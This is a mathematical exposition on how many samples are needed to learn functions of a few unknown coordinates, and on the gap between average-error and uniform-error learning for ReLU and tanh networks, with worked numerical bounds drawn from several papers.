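When the function is a product of coordinates, predicting it correctly on more than three quarters of inputs takes as many samples as identifying the coordinates. Two different products disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so only one product can match the predictor that closely.

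For other targets, identifying the relevant coordinates can be much harder than predicting the label. One example is the function that equals 1 only if all s relevant bits are 1. For s = 3 and random inputs, it equals 1 an eighth of the time, so each label carries only 0.54 bits of information on average, and identifying the coordinates reliably takes about 50 examples instead of 28. For s = 10, it equals 1 on one input in 1,024. A learner will usually see hundreds of examples before the first 1, but it can always predict 0 and be wrong on only 0.1% of inputs.

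### Filling in the truth table

Knowing the relevant bits is not enough if the function of those bits is also unknown. An arbitrary function of s bits has a truth table with 2^s rows. Suppose coin flips decide the rows, and the learner knows which s bits matter. A new random input falls in a row that n examples have missed with probability (1 − 2^(−s))^n, and there the learner can only guess. Its expected error is therefore at least

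½ (1 − 2^(−s))^n.

Getting this down to 1% takes 30 examples for s = 3, about 4,000 for s = 10 and about 4.1 million for s = 20. As s grows, learning the table soon takes far more examples than finding the support. With d = 1,000 and s = 20, finding the support takes at least 138 labels, while the table has 1,048,576 rows.

Exhaustive search can look for the relevant coordinates and the function's table of values at the same time. For each set of s coordinates, the learner groups the examples by their values on those coordinates and discards the set if two examples in the same group have different labels. For each remaining set, the groups and their labels give a table that fits the data.

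For s = 3, two different functions that each depend on at most three bits disagree on at least an eighth of all inputs, because their sum modulo 2 is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most three, and such a polynomial equals 1 on at least an eighth of inputs. A given wrong function therefore fits n random examples with probability at most (7/8)^n. When d = 1,000, there are at most 166,167,000 · 2⁸ candidates, so with 218 examples the chance that any wrong candidate fits them all is below 1%. With a million coordinates, 373 examples are enough.

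More generally, an error of at most ε with probability 99% requires no more than

(ln C(d, s) + 2^s ln 2 + ln 100)/ε

examples. For a fixed ε, this is a constant multiple of the two lower bounds added together, plus a constant. No learner can do much better than exhaustive search in its use of data.

### Noisy labels and Fano's inequality

The counting argument fails when labels are exact real numbers. If the target is a product of three real inputs, a learner that can choose the input values can set each coordinate to a different prime and identify the three relevant coordinates by factoring a single label.

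Noise rules this out. Suppose each label is f(x) plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The number of possible label sequences is now infinite, but each label still carries a limited amount of information about the support. Fano's inequality turns that limit into a lower bound on the probability of error. Comminges and Dalalyan (2011), in *Tight conditions for consistency of variable selection*, apply it to one wave for each support J,

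f_J(x) = √2 cos(2π Σ_{j∈J} x_j),

with x in the unit cube. For uniform inputs, each wave has variance 1, and we can rescale it to have any variance v. The argument has four steps.

1. Draw J at random from the M = C(d, s) supports. The learner's initial uncertainty is ln M, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).
2. Compare a label with pure noise. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data distinguish two distributions, is f_J(x)²/(2σ²) between a normal distribution centred at f_J(x) and one centred at zero. Averaged over x, this is v/(2σ²).
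3. Add up over the examples. The information I that n independent examples carry about J is at most the average divergence from any fixed reference distribution, so I ≤ nv/(2σ²).
4. Apply Fano's inequality, which says that any learner names the wrong support with probability at least 1 − (I + ln 2)/ln M.

The last step holds because at least ln M − I nats of uncertainty remain after the learner has seen the data, and a learner that is rarely wrong can have little uncertainty left. Solving for n, an error probability of at most one half requires

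n ≥ (σ²/v)(ln M − 2 ln 2).

With d = 1,000, s = 3 and a signal as strong as the noise, the lower bound is 18 examples. If the signal has a tenth of the variance of the noise, it is 176. With d = 1,000,000, these numbers rise to 39 and 383.

For upper bounds, Comminges and Dalalyan also assume that f is smooth and that every relevant coordinate has relevance at least some κ > 0. The relevance of coordinate j is the variance that remains after subtracting from f its average over x_j, which equals the total variance of the ANOVA terms that contain j.

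For a fixed s, they show that a learner can identify the support with error probability tending to zero if (log d)/n stays below one constant, and that no learner can if it stays above another. The same condition applies to linear regression. Earlier guarantees for unknown smooth functions allowed d to grow only about as fast as log n, whereas this condition lets d grow exponentially with n.

### When the support itself is hard to find

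For growing s, Comminges and Dalalyan first work in the Gaussian white noise model, an idealised form of regression in which the learner observes f everywhere, with a noise level equivalent to having n samples. They replace the single wave with many waves of random sign, so that no individual wave stands out from the noise.

A simplified version of the construction uses the 3^s waves whose frequencies are −1, 0 or 1 in each relevant coordinate and 0 elsewhere. Each relevant coordinate has a nonzero frequency in two thirds of the waves. If all waves have the same strength and each relevant coordinate has relevance 1, the squared coefficient of each wave is 1/(2 · 3^(s−1)). Because the signs are random, averaging the coefficients gives no information, and the learner has to detect the signal from sums of squares. The divergence from pure noise is then at most (9/4)n²/3^s, whereas for the single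 wave it is proportional to n.

Their version of Fano's inequality says that the error probability is at least 1/4 if the average divergence is at most a quarter of ln M. So a learner needs more than

√(3^s ln C(d, s)/9)

samples to do better than that. For d = 1,000 this is about 595 samples when s = 10 and 192,000 when s = 20. Even naming the coordinates can therefore cost exponentially many samples in s, while d still enters only through a logarithm.

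Comminges and Dalalyan prove that if d grows no faster than a power of n, the largest s for which a learner can find the support in white noise is of order log n. For ordinary regression, they prove that recovery is possible when s is a small enough multiple of log n, but the matching impossibility result remains a conjecture.

Near this limit, a learner may be able to identify the relevant coordinates but not learn the function. With n = 10⁶ samples and s = 14 relevant coordinates, about the natural logarithm of n, the squared-error rate for a function of known coordinates with α = 1 is n^(−2/16), or about 0.18. Identifying the coordinates is still useful because the next data set then needs only 14 measurements per example instead of thousands.

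### The two-part rate

Yang and Tokdar (2014), in *Minimax-optimal nonparametric regression in high dimensions*, study the error of the learned function. Their targets have smoothness α and depend on s unknown coordinates out of d. They prove that the minimax squared average error is, up to constants,

n^(−2α/(2α + s)) + s log(d/s)/n,

if the noise variance and the size of the target are fixed. The first term is the usual cost of learning a function of s known coordinates. The second is the cost of finding them.

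The proof counts functions that are more than ε apart. For one known support, a grid of bumps gives about exp(ε^(−s/α)) such functions, ignoring constants. Yang and Tokdar choose bumps that average to zero along every relevant coordinate, so the resulting functions are pure ANOVA terms of order s. Functions with different supports are then orthogonal, and so they are far apart too. With C(d, s) supports to choose from, the numbers multiply and their logarithms add:

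ln(packing number) ≈ ε^(−s/α) + ln C(d, s).

Yang and Barron proved that the minimax error is the ε at which this equals nε²/σ². The left side is the information needed to distinguish the functions, and the right side is roughly the information that n noisy labels provide about differences of size ε. We take σ = 1. If the first term on the left dominates, nε² = ε^(−s/α), so ε² = n^(−2α/(2α + s)). If the second dominates, ε² = ln C(d, s)/n, which is of order s log(d/s)/n when s is much smaller than d. The sum of these two values of ε² covers both cases.

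For α = 1, the table gives the number of samples, up to constants, that brings each term down to 0.01, which corresponds to an average error of 0.1.

| s | Learning the function | Finding the coordinates, d = 1,000 | Finding the coordinates, d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100,000 | 1,893 | 3,965 |
| 5 | 10 million | 2,974 | 6,429 |
| 10 | 10¹² | 5,393 | 12,305 |

For s = 3, finding the relevant coordinates would take as many samples as learning the function on them only if d were about 10¹⁴⁵. So for a learner with no restrictions on its method or computing time, judged on average error, the number of samples needed depends on the ambient dimension only through its logarithm but grows exponentially with the number of relevant coordinates. Yang and Tokdar conclude that s has to grow more slowly than log n for learning to succeed, unless the target has further structure.

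The theorem assumes that the inputs have a bounded density and that this density stays above some positive constant on a smaller cube inside [0, 1]^d. Inputs confined to a curved surface violate the second condition and can be easier to learn from. A Bayesian method attains the rate, up to powers of log n, by putting a Gaussian process prior on functions of a few randomly chosen coordinates. It does not require knowing s or α in advance.

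A relevant coordinate can also add little to the difficulty of approximation if the target is very smooth along it. Yang and Fan (2026), in *Approximation and learning of anisotropic and mixed smooth functions*, let the target have a different smoothness α_j along each coordinate and show that the difficulty of approximation depends on the sum of all the 1/α_j. The target is infinitely smooth along an irrelevant coordinate, so that coordinate adds nothing to the sum. A coordinate with α_j = 100 adds 0.01, so a thousand of them add as much as ten coordinates of smoothness 1. Deep ReLU networks reach the corresponding minimax learning rates up to logarithmic factors, although the constants can depend on d.

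### Sums of small terms

A sum of low-order terms can depend on many more coordinates at a reasonable cost. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2010), in *Minimax-optimal rates for sparse additive models over kernel classes via convex programming*, consider sums of T functions of one variable each, with the T coordinates unknown. For independent inputs and T ≤ d/4, they prove a lower bound on the squared error of order

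T log(d/T)/n + T n^(−2α/(2α + 1)).

The exponent contains the number of coordinates per term, which is 1, instead of T. With d = 1,000, T = 10 and α = 1, the second part falls to 0.01 at about 32,000 samples. By the same calculation, a general function of ten coordinates needs 10¹² samples.

They also give a method that matches the lower bound whenever T is much smaller than d. It minimises the squared error plus two penalties, one that removes unneeded terms and one that keeps the remaining terms smooth. This minimisation problem is convex, so the method runs in time polynomial in n and d without trying every support.

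Their lower bound allows the sum to grow with the number of terms, T. Capping the sum as a whole doesn't affect the rate in low dimensions, but it can be a strong assumption in high dimensions, where it changes the rate if T is of order √n or more. For α = 2 and T of order n^(4/5), the minimax error doesn't go to zero without the cap, but with it the squared error is at most of order n^(−1/5) √(log n).

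Yang and Tokdar extend the two-part rate to sums of terms that each depend on several coordinates, provided that each coordinate appears in a bounded number of terms. With T terms of s coordinates each, the squared error is about T n^(−2α/(2α + s)) from learning the terms plus Ts log(d)/n from finding their coordinates. Ten smooth functions of pairs, with α = 1, need about a million samples for a squared error of 0.01, although together they can involve 20 coordinates. If the terms differ in difficulty, the hardest one determines the learning error.

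Bhattacharya, Fan and Mukherjee (2023), in *Deep neural networks for nonparametric interaction models with diverging dimension*, show that deep networks can achieve the minimax rate for such sums up to logarithmic factors, even when d exceeds n. In the sparse case, their method first fits all candidate terms with a penalty on the size of each, then drops the small ones and refits the rest. They cite a genetic data set with 1,387 people and about 200,000 genetic markers. Those markers form about 20 billion pairs, so identifying one interacting pair takes at least 35 binary labels. The number of people is therefore not an obvious obstacle, but the number of candidate terms might be.

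### Networks with sparse input layers

A single network can also learn to ignore irrelevant inputs. Feng and Simon (2019), in *Sparse-Input Neural Networks for High-dimensional Nonparametric Regression and Classification*, group the first-layer weights by input. If w_j is the list of weights leaving input j, they add to the training loss a penalty proportional to

(1 − a)‖w_j‖₁ + a‖w_j‖₂

for every j, with a between 0 and 1. The ell-1 part encourages individual weights to be zero. The ell-2 part acts on the whole group. After each gradient step the algorithm shrinks the group, and if the norm of the group is below a threshold it sets all the weights to zero, which disconnects the input.

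For a fixed number of layers and hidden units, Feng and Simon prove an excess risk of order

s^(5/2) log(d)/n.

Feng and Simon's error bound is proportional to log d, where d is the number of inputs, so going from a thousand inputs to a million only doubles it. They also show that the weights on irrelevant inputs converge to zero. Suitable limits on the size of the weights can also give a log d dependence, but the earlier bounds of this kind that they cite fall only as n^(−1/2), where n is the number of samples.

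The polynomial factor s^(5/2) is consistent with the exponential dependence on s because the excess risk here compares the trained network with the best network of the same fixed size that uses s inputs. It leaves out the error of that best network, and a general smooth function of s coordinates needs a network whose size grows exponentially with s. The theorem also assumes that training finds the global minimum of the penalised loss, while the algorithm is only guaranteed to reach a stationary point, a gap that Feng and Simon acknowledge.

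### How soon do the fast rates appear?

Cabannes and Vigogna (2023) warn in *How many samples are needed to leverage smoothness?* that rates like the two-part rate can fail to describe the error until the sample size is enormous. So although the exponent 2α/(2α + s) approaches 1 as α grows, very smooth targets may not be easy to learn with fewer samples.

They consider polynomials of degree at most α in d variables, all of whose derivatives beyond order α are zero. Such a polynomial has C(d + α, α) coefficients. Estimating D coefficients from noisy labels by linear regression has a squared error of at least σ²D/n, so for any learner some polynomial in the class has an expected squared error of at least

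(σ²/n) · C(d + α, α).

For d = 100, a cubic polynomial has 176,851 coefficients and a quartic has 4,598,126. Cabannes and Vigogna conclude that with a million samples in 100 dimensions, a learner can exploit smoothness of order four at most. Their theorem allows coefficients of any size, which makes the class of functions harder to learn than the bounded classes assumed in the usual rates.

One experiment used kernel regression with polynomials of degree five in all the inputs to fit x₁⁵, which depends on a single coordinate. The error depended heavily on the number of inputs. A degree-five polynomial has 6 coefficients with one input and 2,002 with nine, and the method could not take advantage of the fact that only one input mattered.

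If only r of the D coefficients are nonzero, sparsity reduces the factor D in the minimax rate to r log D. A quartic in 100 variables has D = 4,598,126 coefficients, but if it depends on only three of the variables, at most 35 are nonzero. The factor then falls from about 4.6 million to at most 35 · ln(4,598,126), or about 537.

But the same warning applies to s once the relevant coordinates are known. With s = 20 and α = 10, the rate n^(−1/2) would give a squared error of 0.01 from 10,000 samples if we ignore constants. A polynomial of degree ten in 20 variables has 30,045,015 coefficients, so with σ = 1 the lower bound of Cabannes and Vigogna requires about three billion samples for the same error.

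## Why does accuracy at every input cost exponentially many samples?

Some applications need a small error at every input. Berner and colleagues list face recognition for logins, numerical solutions of differential equations, and any system whose inputs in use differ from those in training. For ReLU networks, guaranteeing a small error at every input can take exponentially many samples, even if the target is itself a network of moderate size.

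### The lower bound for ReLU networks

Suppose the class of possible targets contains every ReLU network with d inputs, depth L ≥ 3, width B and weight bound c. For every s up to the smaller of B/3 and d, Berner and colleagues prove that any learner with n samples has an expected L^p error of at least

Ω/(32s)^(1 + s/p) · n^(−1/p − 1/s)

on some target in the class. The labels are free of noise, and the learner may choose its sample points at random or one at a time in light of earlier labels. The number Ω collects the effect of the weight bound. It grows like c^L, and for some ell-q norms it also grows with the width. If the class contains only a rescaled copy of the networks, added to some fixed function, the bound shrinks by the same scale factor.

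For uniform error, p = ∞ and the bound becomes Ω/(32s) · n^(−1/s). A uniform error of ε therefore requires at least

(Ω/(32sε))^s

samples. As an example, take networks of depth 3 and width 48 in which no weight or bias exceeds 1 in absolute value. For a cap on each entry, Ω equals c^L B^(L−1)/48, which is 48 here. With s = 3, a uniform error of 0.01 requires at least 50³ = 125,000 samples. The width allows s to be as large as 16, and then the same error requires at least 3.6 × 10¹⁵ samples.

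### Why the exponent contains s and not d

The hard functions in the proof depend on only s coordinates. If the class contains only functions of three coordinates, the proof still works with s = 3, and the bound does not depend on the input dimension d. The exponent can be d only if all d coordinates interact in the target functions, and the proof needs networks of width at least 3d to form such functions.

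Berner and colleagues give an example using such networks with 15 inputs, width 45, depth 7 and entries of at most 2. Learning them to a uniform error of 1/1024 takes at least 10¹⁶⁰ samples. If we use only hard functions of three coordinates, the bound falls to 10³⁴. This bound is still enormous because seven layers can make a bump very steep, which makes Ω about 22 billion. It does not change if we add more inputs at the same width.

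A simple learner proves that sparse targets escape the curse of dimensionality, which a lower bound that does not depend on d cannot prove by itself. Suppose the target f depends on an unknown set T of s coordinates and is 1-Lipschitz in the maximum norm. We cut each side of the unit cube into k pieces and take all samples at box centres. As in the exhaustive search for juntas, the learner looks for a set S of s coordinates such that samples with equal values on S always have equal labels. At any box centre, it then predicts the label of a sample with the same values on S.

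The true set T passes this test, but a wrong set S might pass too. The learner's predictions are still accurate if, for every box centre x, some sample z agrees with x on all the coordinates in S and T. Then f(z) = f(x) because f depends only on T, and the learner predicts f(z) at x because z agrees with x on S. The prediction is therefore exact at every box centre and off by at most 1/(2k) elsewhere.

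Together, S and T have at most 2s coordinates, so it is enough for the samples to include every combination of values on every set of 2s coordinates. By a union bound, some choice of about

k^(2s) · ln(C(d, 2s) · k^(2s))

samples does this. For s = 3 and k = 10, which gives a uniform error of 0.05, that is 49 million samples for a thousand inputs and 90 million for a million inputs. Like the cost of average error, the cost of uniform error for Lipschitz functions of few coordinates is exponential in s but only logarithmic in d.

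If interactions of any size are possible, the strongest lower bound comes from a value of s that depends on n. With a cap on each entry, Ω does not depend on s, and the bound for uniform error is largest when s is about ln n. At that value n^(−1/s) equals 1/e, so the error is at least about

Ω/(87 ln n),

provided that ln n is no larger than B/3 or d. In this range, squaring the number of samples only halves the bound.

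### How the proof works

The proof hides a bump between the samples, as the argument for Lipschitz functions does, but the bump must now be a network with bounded weights. In one coordinate t, two hidden units can form

½ max(0, t − y + 1/M) − max(0, t − y).

This function is zero up to y − 1/M, rises to 1/(2M) at y, and then falls without end. Let Λ be the same function multiplied by 2M, so that its peak is 1. For s coordinates with centres y₁, …, y_s, the bump is

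max(0, Λ₁(x₁) + … + Λ_s(x_s) − (s − 1)).

Each term Λⱼ is at most 1, so the sum can exceed s − 1 only if every term is positive. The bump is therefore zero unless each of the s coordinates lies within 1/M of its centre, and it does not depend on the other d − s coordinates. For s = 2, M = 10 and centre (0.5, 0.5), the bump equals 1 at the centre, 0.5 at (0.55, 0.5) and 0 at (0.55, 0.55).

The first hidden layer needs three units for each coordinate, two for Λⱼ and one for a constant that helps to subtract s − 1, so s can be at most B/3. The second hidden layer takes the outer maximum, and any further layers only amplify the result. Because the weight bound limits the slope, a narrower bump must also be lower. The construction of Berner and colleagues reaches a height of at least 4Ω/(Ms).

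Let k be n^(1/s) rounded up. The cube of the s relevant coordinates can then be divided into (4k)^s boxes, each with room for one bump. For s = 3 and n = 1,000, k is 10, so there are 40³ = 64,000 boxes, and 2,000 samples can fall in at most 2,000 of them. In general, 2n samples leave at least half the boxes empty.

As in the argument for Lipschitz functions, a deterministic learner samples a fixed sequence of points as long as every value it receives is zero. If none of these points lies in the box containing a bump, the learner returns the same output for the bump and its negative. By the triangle inequality, its average error on the two is at least the bump's L^p norm. At least half the boxes contain no sample points, so the learner's average error over all boxes and both signs is at least half that norm.

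A randomised learner is a random choice among deterministic ones. Each of them has at least this average error over the same list of bumps, so the randomised learner does too. Its expected error on at least one of the bumps must therefore be at least as large as the average. The theorem also covers a random number of samples with mean n. By Markov's inequality, the learner uses at most 2n samples at least half the time, which weakens the bound by another factor of two.

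The two parts of the exponent come from the volume and the height of the bump. An empty box has a volume of order 1/n for any s, which contributes a factor of n^(−1/p) to the L^p error. The box's width is of order n^(−1/s), and the limit on the slope makes the bump's height shrink in proportion to that width. The uniform error depends only on the height.

Measuring the target's derivatives in addition to its values does not help, because the bump's derivatives are also zero outside its box. Berner and colleagues note that their bound therefore covers physics-informed networks, which train on the values of a differential operator.

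### Average error against uniform error

The table gives the smallest number of samples the theorem requires for s = 3. It uses the same example as before, with depth 3, width 48 and entries of at most 1.

| Error | Average error (p = 2) | Uniform error (p = ∞) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | no requirement | 125,000 |
| 0.001 | no requirement | 125 million |
| 0.0001 | 8 | 1.25 × 10¹¹ |

Solving the bound for n shows that the required number of samples grows like ε^(−ps/(p + s)). For s = 3, the exponent is 6/5 for average error and 3 for uniform error. The exponent for average error never exceeds 2, while the exponent for uniform error equals s. The constant for average error also shrinks very fast as s grows, so that bound soon becomes useless in practice.

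Counting the possible networks shows that learning is easy, which a weak lower bound alone does not. With 100 inputs, a network of depth 3 and width 48 has 7,249 weights and biases. If each takes 32 bits, there are at most 2^231,968 such networks. By the union bound used earlier for Boolean circuits, about 16 million random samples are enough to ensure, with probability 99%, that any such network that fits them all is exactly right on at least 99% of inputs. Its average error is then at most a tenth of its largest error. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to the number of weights, and so only linearly with d. However, a narrow bump can still fit into the remaining 1% of inputs, so this does not guarantee accuracy at every input.

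Berner and colleagues make the same point using entropy numbers, which are logarithms of covering counts like this one. As with the circuits, finding a network that fits may still be computationally infeasible.

The spectral Barron functions, which are mixtures of waves with a bounded norm, show a similar contrast. Voigtlaender (2022), in *$L^p$ sampling numbers for the Fourier-analytic Barron space*, proves that with noise-free labels and well-chosen points, the best possible L^p error is of order

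n^(−1/max(p, 2) − α/d),

up to logarithms. For d = 100 and α = 1, an average error of 0.01 takes about 8,300 samples if we ignore constants, and a uniform error of 0.01 takes 10²⁰⁰. The constants may depend on d, and Voigtlaender warns that the good rate for average error might appear only at very large n.

The richness of the class doesn't explain this difference, because the number of bits needed to describe a Barron function to a given accuracy grows at the same rate for every p, up to logarithmic factors. A short description that is accurate at every input exists, but finding it from point samples takes exponentially many of them.

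### The matching upper bound

The rate n^(−1/d) is the worst that can happen for these networks, because bounded weights make a network Lipschitz. Each layer can stretch distances by at most a fixed factor, and the product of these factors bounds the slope of the whole network. With a cap c on each entry, Berner and colleagues show that the method of predicting each box's central value therefore has a uniform error of at most

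d · c^L · B^(L−1) · n^(−1/d).

With s = d, the lower bound depends on n, c, L and B in the same way as the upper bound, and the two differ by a factor of 1,536d². This factor is constant for fixed d, but solving for n raises it to the power d, so it greatly affects the number of samples. In the example with 15 inputs, the lower bound is 10¹⁶⁰ samples and the upper bound is 10²⁴³. Both are too many to collect, so the gap makes no practical difference in this example. Berner and colleagues conjecture that neither bound is optimal.

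### Experiments with teacher and student networks

To look for the effect in ordinary training, Berner and colleagues used random "teacher" networks as targets. The teachers had one or three inputs, depth 5, width 32 and coefficients drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5. The training sets had 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. For each combination of input count and sample size, the team used 40 teachers. For each teacher, they trained "student" networks with three widths, three batch sizes and three random seeds, for a total of 8,640 runs. They judged each training method by its error on the worst teacher and reported the lowest such error.

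The uniform error was clearly larger than the average error. With one input, the uniform error also seemed to level off as the number of samples grew. In one case with 100 samples, the uniform error was 0.0027 and the L² error was 0.00039. The difference came from narrow spikes in the teacher that fell between samples, like the bumps in the proof.

These runs use only one or three inputs, so they cannot test whether the number of samples needed grows exponentially with d. They are also far from the worst case. For networks of this size and 100 samples, the theorem guarantees that every learner has some target on which its expected uniform error is at least 0.21, about eighty times the error on the worst of the random teachers. The reported error is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true minimax error, because testing more teachers could only raise it and trying more training methods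 could only lower it.

Uniform error would also be hard to measure in larger experiments. Berner and colleagues used 2²⁴ random test inputs, about 17 million. A grid with that many points has 256 points per side for d = 3, but only about five per side for d = 10. Random testing for d = 10 would therefore miss most narrow spikes.

### The theory-to-practice gap

Networks of moderate size can represent the bumps exactly, so approximating them is not the obstacle. The "theory-to-practice gap" is the difference between how well networks can approximate a function and how well any method can recover it from samples. In *Sampling Complexity of Deep Approximation Spaces* (2023), Abdeljawad and Grohs credit Grohs and Voigtlaender with the rigorous framework for studying this gap.

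The framework fixes an approximation rate r and a maximum depth L. The class consists of functions with values between −1 and 1 that networks can approximate with uniform error W^(−r) for every number W of nonzero weights, using weights of at most 1. One might hope to recover such a function at a similar rate from n samples. But if H is L/2 rounded down, the uniform error of any method can fall no faster than about

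n^(−(1/d) · r/(r + H)).

For d = 10, r = 2 and L = 4, a network with 10 nonzero weights achieves an error of 0.01. The sample exponent is only 0.05, so recovering the function to the same accuracy takes about 10⁴⁰ samples, ignoring constants. A higher approximation rate helps little, because the sample exponent never exceeds 1/d. If the depth is unlimited, no error rate of n⁻ᶜ with c > 0 is possible.

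The exponent again comes from the height of a bump. A network with depth L and W weights of at most 1 has a slope of at most order W^H. A bump of height h and half-width 1/M has a slope of about hM, so a network can form it only if W^H is at least of order hM. Smaller networks can do little better than output zero, so h can be at most the required error, W^(−r). Combining the two conditions gives a height of order M^(−r/(r + H)). Fitting the bump between n samples requires M to be about n^(1/d).

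Polynomials have no such gap because, as Berner and colleagues point out, n samples exactly determine a polynomial in one variable of degree less than n. If such a polynomial is zero at all n samples, it is zero everywhere, whereas a ReLU network can be zero at every sample and nonzero elsewhere.

For L^p error, Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (*Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, 2025) prove that the exponent can be at most 1/p + (1/d) · r/(r + H). In the example above, this means the average error can't shrink faster than n^(−0.55), whereas the earlier bound allowed n^(−1). Their proof places a single bump at a random point, which has at least an even chance of being more than n^(−1/d)/4 away from every sample in the maximum norm. This leaves room for the bump. They don't know whether the exponent is the best possible.

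Grohs and colleagues extend the result to neural operators, which take a whole function as input, such as the initial state of a physical system. A typical neural operator reduces this function to a list of d numbers and passes the list to an ordinary network. Since d can be arbitrarily large, the term with 1/d disappears, and the L^p error can fall no faster than n^(−1/p), which is also the rate of simple Monte Carlo averaging. The largest error over a convex, compact, infinite-dimensional set of input functions cannot fall at any polynomial rate in n. These results cover several popular designs, including the Fourier neural operator.

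### Smoother activation functions

Abdeljawad and Grohs found a similar limit when they replaced ReLU with the smoother function max(0, x)², which suggests that ReLU's kink at zero is not the cause. As the approximation rate r grows, their upper and lower bounds on the exponent for uniform error approach 8/d and 1/d.

A tanh network that is zero on any small region is zero everywhere, so it cannot form a bump that is exactly zero at the samples. Grohs and Trödler (2026), in *Limitations of Learning Tanh Neural Networks with Finite Precision*, therefore assume that the learner's computer rounds very small values to zero, so the tail of a tanh bump is computed as zero once it is small enough. For 15 inputs, width 45, depth 12, entries of at most 2 and a rounding threshold of 10⁻⁶⁹, they show that any learner with up to 10⁷¹ samples has a worst-case uniform error of at least 0.49.

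Far fewer samples are needed when the labels are exact. In *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks*, Grohs and Trödler (2026) prove that almost any 2P + 1 sample points determine a tanh network with P parameters. The network in the previous example has 21,466 parameters, so 42,933 exact samples would be enough to determine it.

The two results are compatible because exact recovery can be extremely unstable. If the parameters stay in a compact set that excludes degenerate networks, the theorem for exact labels also bounds the uniform error by a constant times the largest error at the samples. The constant depends on the compact set and can be huge. For any choice of up to 10⁷¹ sample points, the finite-precision result gives two networks that differ by at most 2 × 10⁻⁶⁹ at those points but by about 0.5 elsewhere. If the compact set contains close copies of such a pair, the constant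 is at least about 10⁶⁸. Tanh networks therefore avoid the lower bound in exact arithmetic, but a computer with limited precision could not take advantage of this.

### Worst cases and prior knowledge

These bounds all concern the hardest target in a class, and most targets could be easier, but the hard targets are not isolated. Adding the outputs of any network u of width B and a second network of width B gives a network of width 2B with the same depth and the same cap on each entry. If the second network forms a bump in a box that contains no samples, the combined network agrees with u at every sample but differs from it inside the box. Every target of width B therefore has neighbours of width 2B that the learner cannot distinguish from it. A learner that returns u may well be right, but it cannot guarantee this from the samples.

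Knowledge about the target can rule out such neighbours. Berner and colleagues point out that if polynomials approximate the target well, the learner can fit a polynomial and then convert it into a network. This fixes most of the weights in advance, which is very different from ordinary training. *Learning smooth functions in high dimensions* (2024) contains a theorem of this kind. For certain smooth targets, there is a class of networks and a training loss for which every minimiser achieves a near-optimal rate. The networks imitate a method based on sparse polynomials, and training adjusts only the last layer.

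Not every kind of structure is enough. A ridge function has the form g(a · x), so it varies in only one direction a. As the title of *The recovery of ridge functions on the hypercube suffers from the curse* (2019) indicates, even these functions can be too hard to recover if the direction is unknown. A single ReLU unit shows why. On the cube [−1, 1]^d, let

f(x) = max(0, a · x − 0.9),

where each entry of a is either 1/d or −1/d. This function reaches 0.1 at the corner whose signs match those of a, and it is zero unless x is close to that corner. By Hoeffding's inequality, any given sample gives a nonzero label for at most a fraction e^(−0.405d) of the 2^d possible sign patterns. With fewer than e^(0.405d) samples, some pattern therefore gives only zeros, and the learner cannot distinguish f from −f. For d = 100, a uniform error below 0.1 requires at least 4 × 10¹⁷ samples.

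The direction a involves all 100 inputs. If instead the target depends on a single unknown coordinate, with the same bound on its slope, the grid learner described earlier needs only about 1,600 samples to get a uniform error below 0.1 on the same cube.

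## How does the choice of ell-q norm change the bound for uniform error?

Learning ReLU networks to a uniform error of ε takes at least (Ω/(32sε))^s samples, by the theorem of Berner and colleagues, and the choice of norm enters this bound only through Ω. If the ell-q norm of every weight matrix and bias vector is at most c, then

- Ω = c^L · s^(1 − 2/q) / (8 · 3^(2/q)) for q ≤ 2,
- Ω = c^L · B^((L − 1)(1 − 2/q)) / 48 for q ≥ 2.

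For q = ∞ the fraction 2/q is zero, which gives the value c^L B^(L−1)/48 used in the earlier examples. The width B affects Ω only if q is greater than 2.

### Why q = 2 is the dividing line

The lower bound depends on how high a bump the network can produce between the samples without changing its values at them. Later layers can amplify the bump, so Ω reflects how much amplification the cap on the weights allows.

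Take a layer in which each of B units receives the same value v from each of B units below it. If all B² weights equal a, the matrix has ell-q norm a · B^(2/q), so the cap allows a = c · B^(−2/q). Each unit adds up B inputs and passes on

B · a · v = c · B^(1 − 2/q) · v.

The layer could instead have a single nonzero weight of size c, the largest the norm constraint allows, which amplifies the signal by c for any q. The table compares the two options for B = 45 and c = 2.

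| q | Each weight in the full matrix | Amplification by the full matrix | Amplification by a single weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.044 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 13.4 | 2 |
| ∞ | 2 | 90 | 2 |

Concentrating the weights works best for q below 2, and spreading them out works best for q above 2. Berner and colleagues show that any B-by-B matrix with ell-q norm c can stretch the Euclidean length of its input by a factor of at most c for q ≤ 2, and at most c · B^(1 − 2/q) for q ≥ 2. The change at q = 2 therefore does not depend on a particular construction.

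For q ≤ 2, the proof uses a narrow network. A bump in s coordinates needs 3s units in the first hidden layer and 3s weights leading out of them. If 3s entries of equal size share a budget of c, each can be at most c/(3s)^(1/q). This factor appears once in each of the first two layers, and each of the other L − 2 layers multiplies the result by c. A bump that extends 1/M to either side of its centre therefore has height

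c^L / (2M · (3s)^(2/q)).

Setting this equal to 4Ω/(Ms), the height used in the proof, gives the formula for Ω. With s = 15, sharing the budget divides the height by 45² = 2,025 for q = 1, compared with 45 for q = 2.

For q ≥ 2, the proof places as many copies of the first-layer units side by side as the width allows, and every unit in the later layers computes the same bump. Together the layers contribute L − 1 factors of B^(1 − 2/q).

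At q = 2 the two formulas give c^L/24 and c^L/48. Berner and colleagues call the mismatch an artefact of the proof. Both bounds are valid, so we can use the larger one, c^L/24.

### A worked example

Consider again the networks with 15 inputs, width 45 and depth 7, with c = 2 and a uniform error of 1/1024. Then c^L = 128, and s can be any whole number up to 15. For q ≤ 2, substituting the formula for Ω simplifies the lower bound to

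(c^L / (256 · ε · (3s)^(2/q)))^s = (512 / (3s)^(2/q))^s.

For q = 1 this is (512/(9s²))^s. The best choice is s = 3, which gives about 253. The value is about 57 for s = 1, 202 for s = 2 and 160 for s = 4, and it is below 1 from s = 8 onwards.

For q = 2, the bound is (512/(3s))^s. It increases all the way to s = 15, where it equals 11.38¹⁵, or about 7 × 10¹⁵.

For q = ∞ we need the other formula, Ω = 128 · 45⁶/48, which is about 2.2 × 10¹⁰. With s = 15 the bound is (32Ω/15)¹⁵ = (4.7 × 10¹⁰)¹⁵, or about 10¹⁶⁰.

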